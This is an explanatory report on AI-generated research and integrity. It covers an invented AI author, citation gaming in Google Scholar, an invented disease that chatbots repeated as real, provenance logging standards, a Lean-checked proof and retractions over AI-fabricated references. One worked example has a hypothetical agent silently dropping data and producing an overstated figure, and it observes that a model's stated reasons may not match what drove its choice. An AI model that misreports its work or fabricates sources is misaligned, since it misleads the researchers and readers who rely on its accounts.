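In March 2025 Monperrus and colleagues began testing how far an invented author could get without a journal or a preprint server. They called the author Rachel So, an anagram of "e-scholar", and checked that no real researcher in the field published under that name. The papers were about ten pages long and dealt with AI in academic publishing. ScholarQA, a tool that summarises research literature, wrote the early ones, and an agent running on Claude 4.5 wrote later ones. The team set up both systems to cite only works that exist, and avoided medicine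 and the natural sciences, where a false claim could do harm.

Since the usual venues ban AI authors, the team put the papers on an ordinary web server and created a Google Scholar profile for Rachel So. The first paper went online on 11 March. Over the next eight months, the team recorded three responses:

- On 16 August, the journal *PeerJ Computer Science* invited Rachel So to review a manuscript. The team declined.
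- On 26 August, a bachelor's thesis from Luleå University of Technology in Sweden cited one of the papers.
- On 10 November, the AI search engine Perplexity ranked one of the papers as its top source for a question about journals' policies on AI-generated content.

It is unclear how many papers this took. The team's article gives the output as "10+", 13 and fewer than 15 in different places, but its table lists 16 titles. The dates may explain part of the difference, since the abstract covers the period to October and the table runs to November.

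One case shows that an author who doesn't exist can get a profile, a citation and an invitation to review, but not how often this would happen. The team also had no comparison, such as similar papers under an unknown human name, so the results don't show whether it mattered that the author was an AI. The topic may also have helped, since many people were looking for material on AI authorship in 2025 and an invented hydrologist might have attracted no attention.

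The Perplexity result is the weakest of the three. The query was "policy for AI-generated content in academic journals", and the paper's title was "Policy of Academic Journals Towards AI-generated Content". Monperrus and colleagues take the ranking as a sign that quality-control algorithms recognised the paper as uniquely valuable. The similar wording of the query and the title explains the ranking at least as well.

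The invitation is more worrying. Editors often find reviewers by searching for people who have published on a manuscript's topic, and this editor apparently didn't notice that Rachel So was an AI. If the team had accepted and let the system write the review, the manuscript's authors would have received a review from a reviewer that could not be held accountable for it. The team's proposed human-only identifier would have helped only if the editor had asked for one.

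The ethics of the project are mixed. Every paper stated that Rachel So "is an AI scientist", but the Google Scholar profile did not. The team rejected a plainer name, "Rachel AI-Generated", because they expected the stigma around AI to distort the results. They think the student who cited the paper probably didn't know that an AI had written it, and they chose not to tell the editor. They argue that a handful of papers is negligible next to citation cartels and predatory journals, and that they broke no publisher's rules.

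Keeping quiet at first was defensible, because an editor who knew about the test could not have shown whether editors normally check. But the team had its result as soon as the invitation arrived, and could then have told the editor and the student with little harm to the study. The team also lists one of Rachel So's papers among its own references without marking the author as an AI, so a reader could easily repeat the student's mistake.

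### Other unusual authors in Google Scholar

Google Scholar had the same weakness fifteen years earlier. In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, invented a researcher called Ike Antkare and gave him about 100 computer-generated papers that cited one another. Antkare reached an h-index of 94, meaning 94 of the papers had at least 94 citations each.

In June 2024 Nick Wise, who investigates paper mills, showed Richardson an advertisement from a company that sold citations. The advertisement showed the Google Scholar profiles of 18 apparent clients, who seemed to have bought 50 to 500 citations each. Many of the citations came from papers of mathematical gibberish listed under author names such as Pythagoras and Galileo.

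Richardson and Wise responded by making a cat called Larry the sole author of 12 nonsense papers. Another 12 nonsense papers each cited all of Larry's, which should have produced 144 citations. Google Scholar missed the citations to one paper, so Larry got 132 citations (11 × 12) and an h-index of 11. Larry's citation count beat the 107 of F.D.C. Willard, the physicist's cat. The project took about an hour of work.

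Google Scholar removed Larry's papers after a week but left the fake papers that cited the company's clients. The company also advertised results in Scopus, but Richardson found no evidence that it had raised these clients' citation counts there. This suggests that an index that selects its journals keeps out the crudest fakes. Some bought citations could still get in, because some clients' citations came from dozens of papers in a single suspicious journal, and a selective index could accept such a journal by mistake.

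Oxylabs' *Meet ChatGPT, the Published Scholar* reports that a Google Scholar search suggested more than 400 articles with ChatGPT as an author. Staff at Oxylabs, a company that sells web-scraping tools, checked the articles by hand and could confirm ChatGPT as an author of only 42, of which 19 were peer-reviewed. Search results for an author's name can thus be wrong about nine times in ten, at least when the name is also a popular research topic.

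| Author | Papers | What Google Scholar counted | Who cited them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ike Antkare, 2010 | About 100 | h-index of 94 | Mostly Antkare's own papers |
| Larry the cat, 2024 | 12 | 132 citations, h-index of 11 | 12 papers by the same team |
| Rachel So, 2025 | 10 to 16 | A handful of citations | At least one student |
| ChatGPT, to January 2026 | 42 | 1,952 citations, h-index of 7 | Mainly other researchers |

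ChatGPT has almost 15 times as many citations as Larry but a lower h-index, because two editorials account for more than 1,500 of ChatGPT's citations. The journal that published one of them, Siobhan O'Connor's editorial on nursing education, later removed ChatGPT from the byline. Oxylabs still counted the editorial's 697 citations towards ChatGPT's total, so correcting a byline does not necessarily correct an author's statistics.

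Other papers have ordinary names on the byline but contain undeclared AI text. In 2024 Jutta Haider and colleagues at the University of Borås searched Google Scholar for phrases that ChatGPT often produced, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They found 139 papers with undeclared or deceptive AI use. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. The search could only find papers that still contained these phrases, so it can't be used to estimate the total.

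### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who had submitted GPT-3's paper about itself in 2022, later invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly discoloured the eyelids of people exposed to blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the aim was to show students where language models get their information. In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström's team published two blog posts and two preprints about the disease.

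One preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May 2024. None of its listed authors exists, and the first author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". It describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" for funding. A specialist could have noticed less obvious clues. The preprint gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red, and mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. Two of its references have "bixonimania" in their titles and are dated 2023, before the team had begun to circulate the term.

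By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot had described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini had attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which cites a report in *Nature*. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which makes the mistake easier. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those out.

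Osmanovic Thunström mainly attributes the answers to training data, but live web search seems a likelier explanation for the early ones. They appeared within weeks of the first blog post, and companies usually take months to train and release a model. If live search was the source, a chatbot can repeat a false paper's claims almost as soon as a search engine indexes the paper.

In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published a study that mentioned the disease. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes and found that those with more severe cases spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition and cited the preprint. Their measurements did not depend on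 this claim.

*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026. Preprints.org withdrew the preprint on 10 April, 23 months after posting it and three days after *Nature* reported the experiment. *Smithsonian* magazine concludes that the scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. That is probably right, although someone who read only the abstract would have missed the made-up participants and the joke about funding.

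Osmanovic Thunström consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm, but the experiment was still riskier than Project Rachel because people act on medical advice from chatbots. Both teams disclosed the truth inside their papers, so the disclosures protected only people who opened the papers.

Journals can also make this mistake outside experiments. In 2025 *Medicine*, a Wolters Kluwer journal, published a case report about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Investigators believed its images came from a 2015 satirical paper about a condition of the same name. Retraction Watch (2025) reported the case on 15 August, and a week later the journal retracted the report and five others with shared authors. Web of Science showed no citations to any of the six, so the false report had probably not spread far.

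### How repetition makes a false paper look reliable

A false paper gains credibility because each new mention looks like separate evidence. For example, an invented paper might claim that soil moisture readings halve the error in flood forecasts. Google Scholar lists it, a student cites it in a thesis, and a review article repeats the claim. An AI search tool then summarises the review for an engineer at a water authority, with links to all three sources. They appear to the engineer to confirm each other, even though nobody did the study they rely on.

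Osmanovic Thunström similarly reports that chatbots presented bixonimania as more real after the *Cureus* article cited it. The interview gives no counts of answers before and after, so the size of the effect is unknown.

An AI summary also removes clues such as the name Sideshow Bob, which might make a reader of the preprint suspicious. The chatbot repeats only the claim, in the tone of a textbook, and that tone can mislead other models. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, which used 3.4 million prompts to test 20 language models. The study found that existing safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language.

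Corrections spread less evenly than the original claim. Several AI systems began to answer correctly about bixonimania after *Nature* exposed it, and Google Scholar similarly removed Larry's papers after the cat became famous. A false paper that nobody writes about may stay in circulation for years. Even a deleted paper can remain on other sites, as the article falsely attributed to Spinellis did on Semantic Scholar.

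### What a reader can check

The most useful step is to open the paper itself. Rachel So's papers included a statement that their author was an AI, and the bixonimania preprint contained obvious signs that it was a joke. It also helps to check who hosts the file. Many researchers keep copies on personal websites, but usually a journal, repository or preprint server has a version too. If the only copy is on an unfamiliar website, an editor or moderator may never have seen it.

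If a journal says a selective index covers it, the reader can look it up in that index and check that the coverage includes the year the paper was published. A journal missing from the index may be new, small or local, so its absence is a reason to look further but doesn't prove fraud.

Author profiles deserve more suspicion than they usually get. A university email address doesn't prove that an author is real, since Larry had one. A long list of recent papers is no longer a clear warning sign, because real researchers who use AI can also write a dozen in eight months. It is more telling if there is no staff page, talk, colleague who has worked with the author, or other trace of them beyond the papers and the profile.

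A citation count means little until the reader opens some of the citing papers. One author's real papers usually differ widely in how often they are cited, but eleven of Larry's papers had exactly 12 citations each, all from the same 12 documents. Readers can also check whether a citing paper refers to the work in its text. Richardson found one that listed 53 references but cited none after the 40th in its text. The last six were all to work by a client of the citation seller.

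References are also worth checking, starting with those that support the main claim. Searching for the two 2023 articles on bixonimania would have quickly exposed the preprint, but this check would not have exposed Rachel So, whose references were real.

Readers who get an answer from an AI search tool should follow each link back to whoever collected the data. Ten pages that all rely on one preprint count as one source. In the flood example, the engineer would arrive at a single paper by an unknown author, and should ask that author for the gauge readings before changing any forecasts.

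## Keeping a record that makes AI-produced research traceable

When an AI agent carries out an analysis, no person remembers doing it, so an author who is asked about it depends on saved files. These files make up a provenance record, which is evidence of how a result was produced and which people, models, data and code were involved.

A good record lets a stranger find the person responsible for the paper, see which steps a model took, rerun or check those steps, and find any later corrections. The authors may soon need the record almost as much as a stranger does, because doctoral students leave, collaborators move to other research, and developers replace their agents.

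### What to keep

Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, want researchers to treat their use of AI as a package of files that others can inspect, much like a dataset. The package would include at least the model's name and version, its settings, the prompts and logs, the outputs, and a record of what people changed. A study that an agent ran from start to finish would also need its data, its code and a guarantor.

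| Part of the record | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|
| Named guarantor with a lasting address | Ask a question and expect an answer |
| Model, exact version and settings | Look up known faults, or run the model again if it still exists |
| Prompts and agent logs | See what people asked for and what the agent did at each step |
| Code, with a list of the software it needs | Recalculate the results without the model |
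| Data, before and after cleaning | See what the agent removed or changed |
| Human decisions | Learn who chose, approved or checked something, and what nobody checked |
| Timestamps | Work out whether a choice came before or after the results |
| File hashes | Confirm that a file is the one the authors used |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma gives a completely different string, so two people who get the same hash almost certainly have the same file. For example, Zenodo shows a 32-character hash beginning "b036fcaa" beside the PDF of Crossref and DataCite's *Why metadata matters for research integrity and how to contribute* (2026). That hash uses MD5, an old method that reliably catches a damaged download. But people can build two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a record meant to settle disputes should use a newer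 method such as SHA-256.

The parts of the record also need to be linked. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, note that software for running agents may save prompts and responses but usually keeps them apart from the rest of the workflow. A reader with the complete logs and spreadsheets still can't tell which prompt affected which number. Souza and colleagues want a record to show what data led an agent to a decision, which later results that decision affected, and where an error was introduced.

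### Settling a dispute about one number

Suppose the flood paper says that soil moisture readings reduce the average error in forecasts of peak river level by 25%. An engineer at the water authority repeats the comparison with the authority's own list of floods and gets 20%. The engineer writes to the hydrologist, who is the guarantor and has this record:

| Time (UTC) | Who or what | Step | File |
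|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:10 | Hydrologist | Asked the agent whether soil moisture readings improve the forecasts, and supplied the data | Raw data: 60 floods, hash 3f9a… |
| 6 March, 10:42 | Agent, version 4.1 | Wrote and ran a cleaning script that removed 12 floods. Reason in the log: "soil sensor flat for 24 hours, probably faulty" | Cleaned data: 48 floods, hash c07e… |
| 9 March, 14:05 | Agent, version 4.1 | Compared forecasts with and without the readings. Average error fell from 40 cm to 30 cm | Results: hash 81d2… |
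| 12 March, 16:30 | Statistician | Re-ran the comparison on the cleaned data and got the same result | Results: hash 81d2… |
| 14 March, 11:20 | Hydrologist | Approved the paper. Nobody had reviewed the cleaning script | Manuscript: hash e65b… |

The hydrologist works backwards from the disputed number. A fall from 40 cm to 30 cm is 25%, so the paper's arithmetic is right, but the calculation used only 48 of the 60 floods on the engineer's list. The hydrologist checks the raw data for the 12 missing floods. The sensors were working, but their readings were flat because the soil was saturated.

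In those 12 floods the readings didn't help, and the average error was 40 cm with or without them. With all 60 floods included, the average error using the readings is:

(48 × 30 + 12 × 40) / 60 = 32 cm

That is a fall of 20% from 40 cm, as the engineer found. The paper's figure was right for floods on unsaturated ground, but the paper presented it as the figure for all floods. The hydrologist sends the journal a correction and adds a dated entry to the record, leaving the old entries in place so that later readers can see what changed.

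The statistician's check could not have caught this, because re-running the code on the cleaned data only confirms the arithmetic. Testing another year's data would also have missed it if the same cleaning script had run first. The raw file and the entry showing when the 12 floods disappeared settled the dispute. Without them, the hydrologist and the engineer would have had two different numbers and might have suspected each other's data.

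The script is more reliable than the reason given in the log. The script shows which floods it removed, but a model's explanation of its own choice is more generated text and may not describe what led to that choice.

### Which standards can hold the record

The most useful standard for recording the steps is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains that PROV describes the history of a thing using entities (such as files and charts), activities (the steps that use and produce them) and agents (whoever or whatever has some responsibility for a step). In its example, Betty, a blogger, suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She traces the chart back to the government data behind it and finds that Derek, of Chart Generators Inc, compiled the chart.

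In the flood record, the cleaned data is an entity, the cleaning is the activity that generated it from the raw data, and the AI system is the agent associated with that activity. PROV can also mark one file as a revision of another, so it can record the hydrologist's correction.

PROV's idea of responsibility is looser than accountability, because it allows software to be a responsible agent. But PROV also has an "acted on behalf of" relation, which the primer uses to connect Derek to his employer. A record of an AI-run study should use the same relation to connect the AI system to a person.

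PROV has no ready-made terms for prompts or language models. Souza and colleagues added them in PROV-AGENT, along with terms for model settings, responses and the decisions that follow. They applied it to a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model helps choose how to print each layer and a bad choice can affect later layers. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. Their work shows that such a record is possible, but it doesn't yet show that outsiders can use one to find real errors.

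Some models that steer experiments, such as classifiers, have no prompts to save. For those, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that the record should connect the model's state and input to the rule that turned its output into an action, and to what happened next. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that PROV does not directly express whether a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. PROV can show that the 25% came from 48 floods, but a person still has to notice that 48 floods don't support a claim about all the floods.

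CRediT can record part of what the humans contributed. The hydrologist would be credited with conceptualization and the statistician with validation, though "validation" doesn't specify which file the statistician used. According to *Market Dynamics, Governance and Open Research Metadata in the AI Era* (2026), contribution statements are also not always machine-readable, and publishers do not always send the machine-readable ones to Crossref.

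The Crossref and DataCite guide, published in April 2026, covers the public part of the record. Crossref's *Why metadata matters for research integrity and how to contribute* lists the elements the guide explains, including contributors and their roles, affiliations, dates, funding, versions, corrections and retractions, references, peer reviews, and links to related works. None of the listed elements is meant for recording what an AI system did. However, authors can deposit the provenance record in a repository, get a DOI for it, and have the publisher link it to the paper's DOI as a related work.

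Amdekar (2026), in *Supporting discoverability and research integrity with best metadata practices*, describes new Crossref fields that let publishers give a version number for articles, preprints and datasets, and mark a preprint as withdrawn or removed. If the hydrologist corrects the 25% figure, a reader who has only the DOI can find out about the correction, provided the publisher fills in the fields.

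### Proposals for describing AI contributions

Publishers still have no common format for AI disclosures. STM published a classification in September 2025, but it offers this as a framework from which each publisher can write its own policy, so two publishers could both follow it and still collect different information.

The most advanced attempt at a shared standard is a consultation backed by STM, COPE, the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy. Its July 2026 working document, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), proposes that authors disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", even if a person later checked the result. Authors would sort these uses into 18 research tasks, from generating ideas to editing text. Data cleaning is one of these tasks, so the flood paper would have needed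 a disclosure covering the step that lost 12 floods.

The people consulted disagree about whether authors should also describe how they checked the AI's output. Some think readers need this to judge the oversight, and others think it would be far too much work. Weaver and colleagues give examples that range from a one-sentence statement that the authors reviewed everything to an account of who re-ran which analysis against the raw data. The longer kind would have helped here, because if the statistician had needed to write down which data they used, they might have noticed that it wasn't the raw file.

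This standard isn't finished, so no journal can have adopted it. The second consultation closed on 16 October, and in *AI disclosure in research* (2026) STM promised a third, on a draft standard, by the end of the year. The standard will at first cover only peer-reviewed articles, not preprints, datasets or code.

NISO, the American standards body responsible for CRediT, is further behind. NISO (2026) lists standards for disclosing AI use among several suggestions from a meeting held early in the year. In June it reported support for a "minimum provenance payload". NISO's *Workshops Highlight Standards Needed for Tracking Provenance, Attribution, and Usage* (2026) explains that this payload would describe scholarly content that someone supplies to an AI system. It might help trace a chatbot's answer back to an article, but it would not record what a chatbot contributed to that article.

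Researchers' own proposals are mostly prototypes. Binkyte and colleagues describe their work as a position paper with a demonstration on one task, in which a small language model drafted a literature review from human-written notes. PROV-AGENT comes with open-source software. *AICID* (2026), which proposes identifiers for AI systems linked to their operators' ORCID iDs, has an early test version. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that a journal or conference try out a machine-readable provenance form in its submission system and publish the results. This seems the best next step because it would show how much of the form authors are willing to fill in.

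Experience with ordinary software suggests that researchers won't fill in much of the record by hand. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) asks them to cite the exact version of each main program and to list the rest in a machine-readable file. But it also reports that in 90 biology articles, at most 43% of software mentions came with a formal citation. Larger studies found 16–25%. An agent that writes its own version number and settings into the log will probably produce a better record than an author who has to remember them.

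### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematicians can sometimes do without much of this record. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Alpöge published a four-page note instead of an ordinary paper. The proof is about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge acknowledged he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. By the usual standard he would be a poor guarantor, since he could not explain the work. Yet a day later the maintainers of Lean and its main library announced full confidence in the proof.

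They could do this because Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It makes no difference who or what wrote the steps. But the kernel's approval is only part of the case. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, sets out questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them for Alpöge's proof:

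1. Is the formal statement the right one? The hypothesis was already defined in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts in number theory had vetted the definition.
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one? Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved. One of them, Comparator, also takes a list of permitted axioms, Reservoir notes, so it can catch a proof that relies on an extra assumption.
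4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. All of them worked from an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

None of these answers depends on the honesty of Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, or on any one checker. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), with the software versions, finishing times, file hashes and commands needed to repeat them. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the 7.7 GB file, confirm its hash and try a different checker. The fastest one took less than four minutes. Being able to repeat the checks independently matters because Sutherland ran them with Claude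 Code, another Anthropic product, which might look like a conflict of interest.

The log is also a good example because it includes what went wrong. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof. In another checker, five of the 175,187 files failed until Sutherland raised a limit they had hit. Someone who has the same problems can see that the tools caused them, not an error in the proof.

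People still have to judge whether the statement checked this way matches the paper's claim. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but never a proof of it, so this kind of mistake shows up when someone tries to prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume so.

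The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its definition in Mathlib is short. A formal proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena reports never meeting anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases. If one of those definitions were wrong, a flawless proof could still be about the wrong groups.

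A formal check can show that a theorem is true without any logs of the work, but it can't show who had the idea. In his note, Alpöge traces the argument to an older technique called Stepanov's method and credits Claude with the decisive idea. Readers have to trust him about Claude's contribution unless they can see the session logs.

The proof also lacks a full explanation. On 23 November Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. He plans a proper write-up and expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument a great deal.

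More mathematicians will be able to rely on formal proof checking as it takes less work. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 person-years. This year Anthropic's system formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Models that nobody can run again

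Readers can't always check an AI's work by running it again, because the developer may have retired the model, never released it, or changed it without changing its name. The record therefore needs dates as well as a version.

The loss is smaller if the authors saved the model's outputs. The engineer can recalculate the 25% without version 4.1 of the agent, because the scripts it wrote run on any computer. But nobody can answer new questions about the agent, such as whether it would have kept the 12 floods if the hydrologist had warned it about saturated soil. Researchers who expect such questions could use a model with downloadable weights and archive a copy, though it may be less capable than the best commercial model.

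Even when the model is still available, a second run may give a different result. Binkyte and colleagues note that language models can give different answers to the same prompt under fixed settings, so they aim for functionally similar runs and accept that the text will differ. A different answer on the second run is therefore no evidence that the log is false. But if the hydrologist runs the agent ten more times and it removes the 12 floods in four of them, the published figure depended partly on chance, and the paper should have reported this. For a study that an agent mostly carried out, several runs and a report of how much they varied would be more useful than one run with a perfect log.

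### Signed and independently held logs

A log is an ordinary file that its owner can edit, and Binkyte and colleagues warn that someone could do so afterwards to misrepresent how they used AI. Hashes don't prevent this if the authors keep both the log and the hashes, because they can edit the log and calculate new hashes.

If the hydrologist digitally signs the log, anyone can confirm who vouched for it and that nobody has changed it since. But the hydrologist could have edited it before signing, so the signature adds only a little. A copy of the log's hash held by an independent party is better evidence. Suppose a university repository received the hash on 14 March. If the hydrologist rewrote the log in September, after the engineer's email, its hash would no longer match the repository's copy. The repository needs only the hash, which costs almost nothing to store, so the log's contents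 stay private.

The AI company could provide stronger evidence by signing each response as the model produces it. Any change the hydrologist then made to the agent's words would invalidate the signature. This helps less when the company is also the author, as OpenAI was for the unit distance proof, because the same organisation runs the model, holds the log and signs it. In that case, someone outside the company should hold a copy of the log.

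Signatures and deposits show that a log is unaltered, but not that it is complete. A researcher could run an agent ten times, keep the run with the most impressive result, and deposit a genuine log of that run alone. The provider's account records could reveal the other nine runs if the researcher or an investigator could get them. It would be simpler for researchers to deposit a short plan before they start, with the number of runs they intend to do, and then account for every run.

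### Confidential data and small groups

Some logs contain patients' details, unpublished results or security flaws. Binkyte and colleagues suggest giving different people different amounts of access. A reviewer might see a summary of the settings and the hashes, while a trusted auditor sees redacted logs. In their demonstration, they replaced the transcripts with hashes, so that anyone later allowed to see the originals can confirm that they match. This works well for long passages, but a hash of something short, such as a date of birth, gives little protection because anyone can hash every possible date and look for a match. Authors should leave such details out or combine them with a long random string before hashing.

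Checking a proof can also take more computing power than the reviewer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He refused to comment on the work until he had seen the code compile, so the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and got back roughly 100 lines. Few outsiders could have done this much without help from the company whose work they were checking.

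Keeping records also takes time, and a group of three has no data manager, so a rule that every study must have a full PROV file would mostly favour large laboratories. Binkyte and colleagues would record only the interactions that materially influenced the results, and leave out casual or exploratory use. For the flood paper, that could mean one folder in the university's repository with the raw data, the scripts, the agent's exported log and a one-page list of who decided and checked what. If someone had been saving the files since 3 March, the hydrologist could put the folder together in an afternoon.

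## Assigning responsibility when AI-produced work is wrong

A provenance record can show where an error entered a paper, but a person still has to read it and correct the paper. In the flood example, the hydrologist did both. If nobody had answered the engineer's email, the engineer would have needed help from an editor, a university or a preprint server, each of which can do only part of that work.

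### From a complaint to a correction

Suppose the flood paper appeared in a journal and on arXiv, and its only named author never replies. The engineer can complain to the journal's editor, who can refer the case to the author's university. The engineer should also report the preprint, because a retraction by the journal doesn't change the copy on arXiv.

| Who | What they can do | What they need |
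|---|---|---|
| Author or guarantor | Find the cause, send a correction or ask for a retraction | The data and logs |
| Journal | Add an editor's note, publish a correction or retract the paper | Evidence of the error, and someone who can supply the right result |
| University | Demand files, investigate misconduct and discipline people | An author who works or studies there |
| Preprint server | Note a concern, withdraw the paper or suspend its authors | Evidence that the paper broke its rules |

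An editor can retract a paper without its author's help, and COPE already tells journals to do so when accountability is uncertain. Correcting a paper is harder. In the flood example, somebody had to open the raw data to find the right figure. Without that person, the editor could only retract the whole paper, and readers would lose the part that was right.

A university investigation stalls if the byline names only an AI system or an invented researcher, because no university employs the named author. The company that runs the AI system may know who used it, but an editor can't force the company to release its records.

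### A retraction in Hong Kong

A paper from the University of Hong Kong (HKU) went through most of this process in two months. On 17 October 2025, the Springer Nature journal *China Population and Development Studies* published "Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong". The first author was a doctoral student, and the corresponding author was Paul Yip, an associate dean. By 11 November, at least 20 of the 61 references appeared not to exist and Yip had apologised, according to The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025).

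The journal at first defended the paper. In a notice quoted in The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation*, it acknowledged errors in the references but maintained that the data and main conclusions were unaffected. The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references* reported that Springer Nature added an editor's note on 14 November about an investigation under COPE's guidelines.

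HKU announced its own findings on 17 December. It confirmed that AI had invented references and said it had taken disciplinary action, according to RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025). The Standard's *HKU professor steps down after probe finds AI generated fake references* adds that the student had not declared the AI use, that Yip had applied to retract the paper, and that HKU would make all its researchers take training on AI. Yip also stepped down as associate dean. Springer Nature issued a retraction note that month admitting that the editorial office had failed to check the references, according to VnExpress' *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found*.

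The student, the editors and the professor, Yip, could each have caught the mistake. Yip perhaps had the best chance, because one of the references that nobody could find listed Yip as a co-author. The student added the references, but Yip had signed the paper and gave up a senior post over the mistake.

This case was unusually easy because Yip answered questions, HKU had authority over both the student and the professor, and anyone could look up the references. An error in how an agent cleaned its data would have been much harder to find. Invented references are common enough that other journals will face similar complaints. Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026) mentions a World Bank paper with at least 14 fake references and a Springer Nature article in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist.

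### Penalties for the people who sign

An AI system has nothing to lose, so penalties have to fall on people. A university can discipline someone for misconduct, a journal or conference can refuse their later submissions, and a preprint server can stop them from posting. A retraction can also hurt its authors' reputations, though it isn't always a punishment. Nathan Georgette, for example, discovered an error in a paper written at age 16 and retracted the paper in 2012, according to Retraction Watch.

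arXiv announced its penalty in May 2026. Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, said it would apply when a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked an AI's output. 404 Media gives Dietterich's examples, which include invented references and a chatbot's leftover instruction to replace illustrative data with real numbers. The authors would lose the right to post for a year. After that, arXiv would take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. The Next Web called this the first formal penalty for such papers by a major preprint platform.

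In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described somewhat milder terms to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year's suspension. Only some then have to submit peer-reviewed work, depending on why arXiv suspended them. This restriction typically ends after three such papers.

arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. If someone added a researcher's name without permission, arXiv would generally refer the case to the relevant institution. For a collaboration of thousands, it would let the group identify and punish the member who posted the paper, though it might suspend that person as well. Sigurðsson said that outsiders had several times submitted papers in a collaboration's name without telling it.

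Dietterich argued that if authors haven't checked an AI's output, readers can't trust anything in the paper. The Hong Kong journal took nearly the opposite view in its first notice. It had a point about the data, since an invented reference doesn't make a birth rate wrong. But readers rarely recalculate the data and rely on the authors to have been careful. When a third of the references are missing, readers have good reason to doubt the rest of the paper until somebody rechecks it. A single bad reference in a long list might deserve only a correction.

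The high standard of proof protects authors whose own writing looks like AI text to a detector. It also means that someone who posts an AI-generated paper unread can escape the ban if the text contains no obvious slips. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv might not be able to enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers, but Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools don't stay useful for long because AI systems and their users keep changing.

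### arXiv's cap on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv also began limiting each person to two new papers per calendar month. Its limit of three active submissions at a time dates from 2024, according to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

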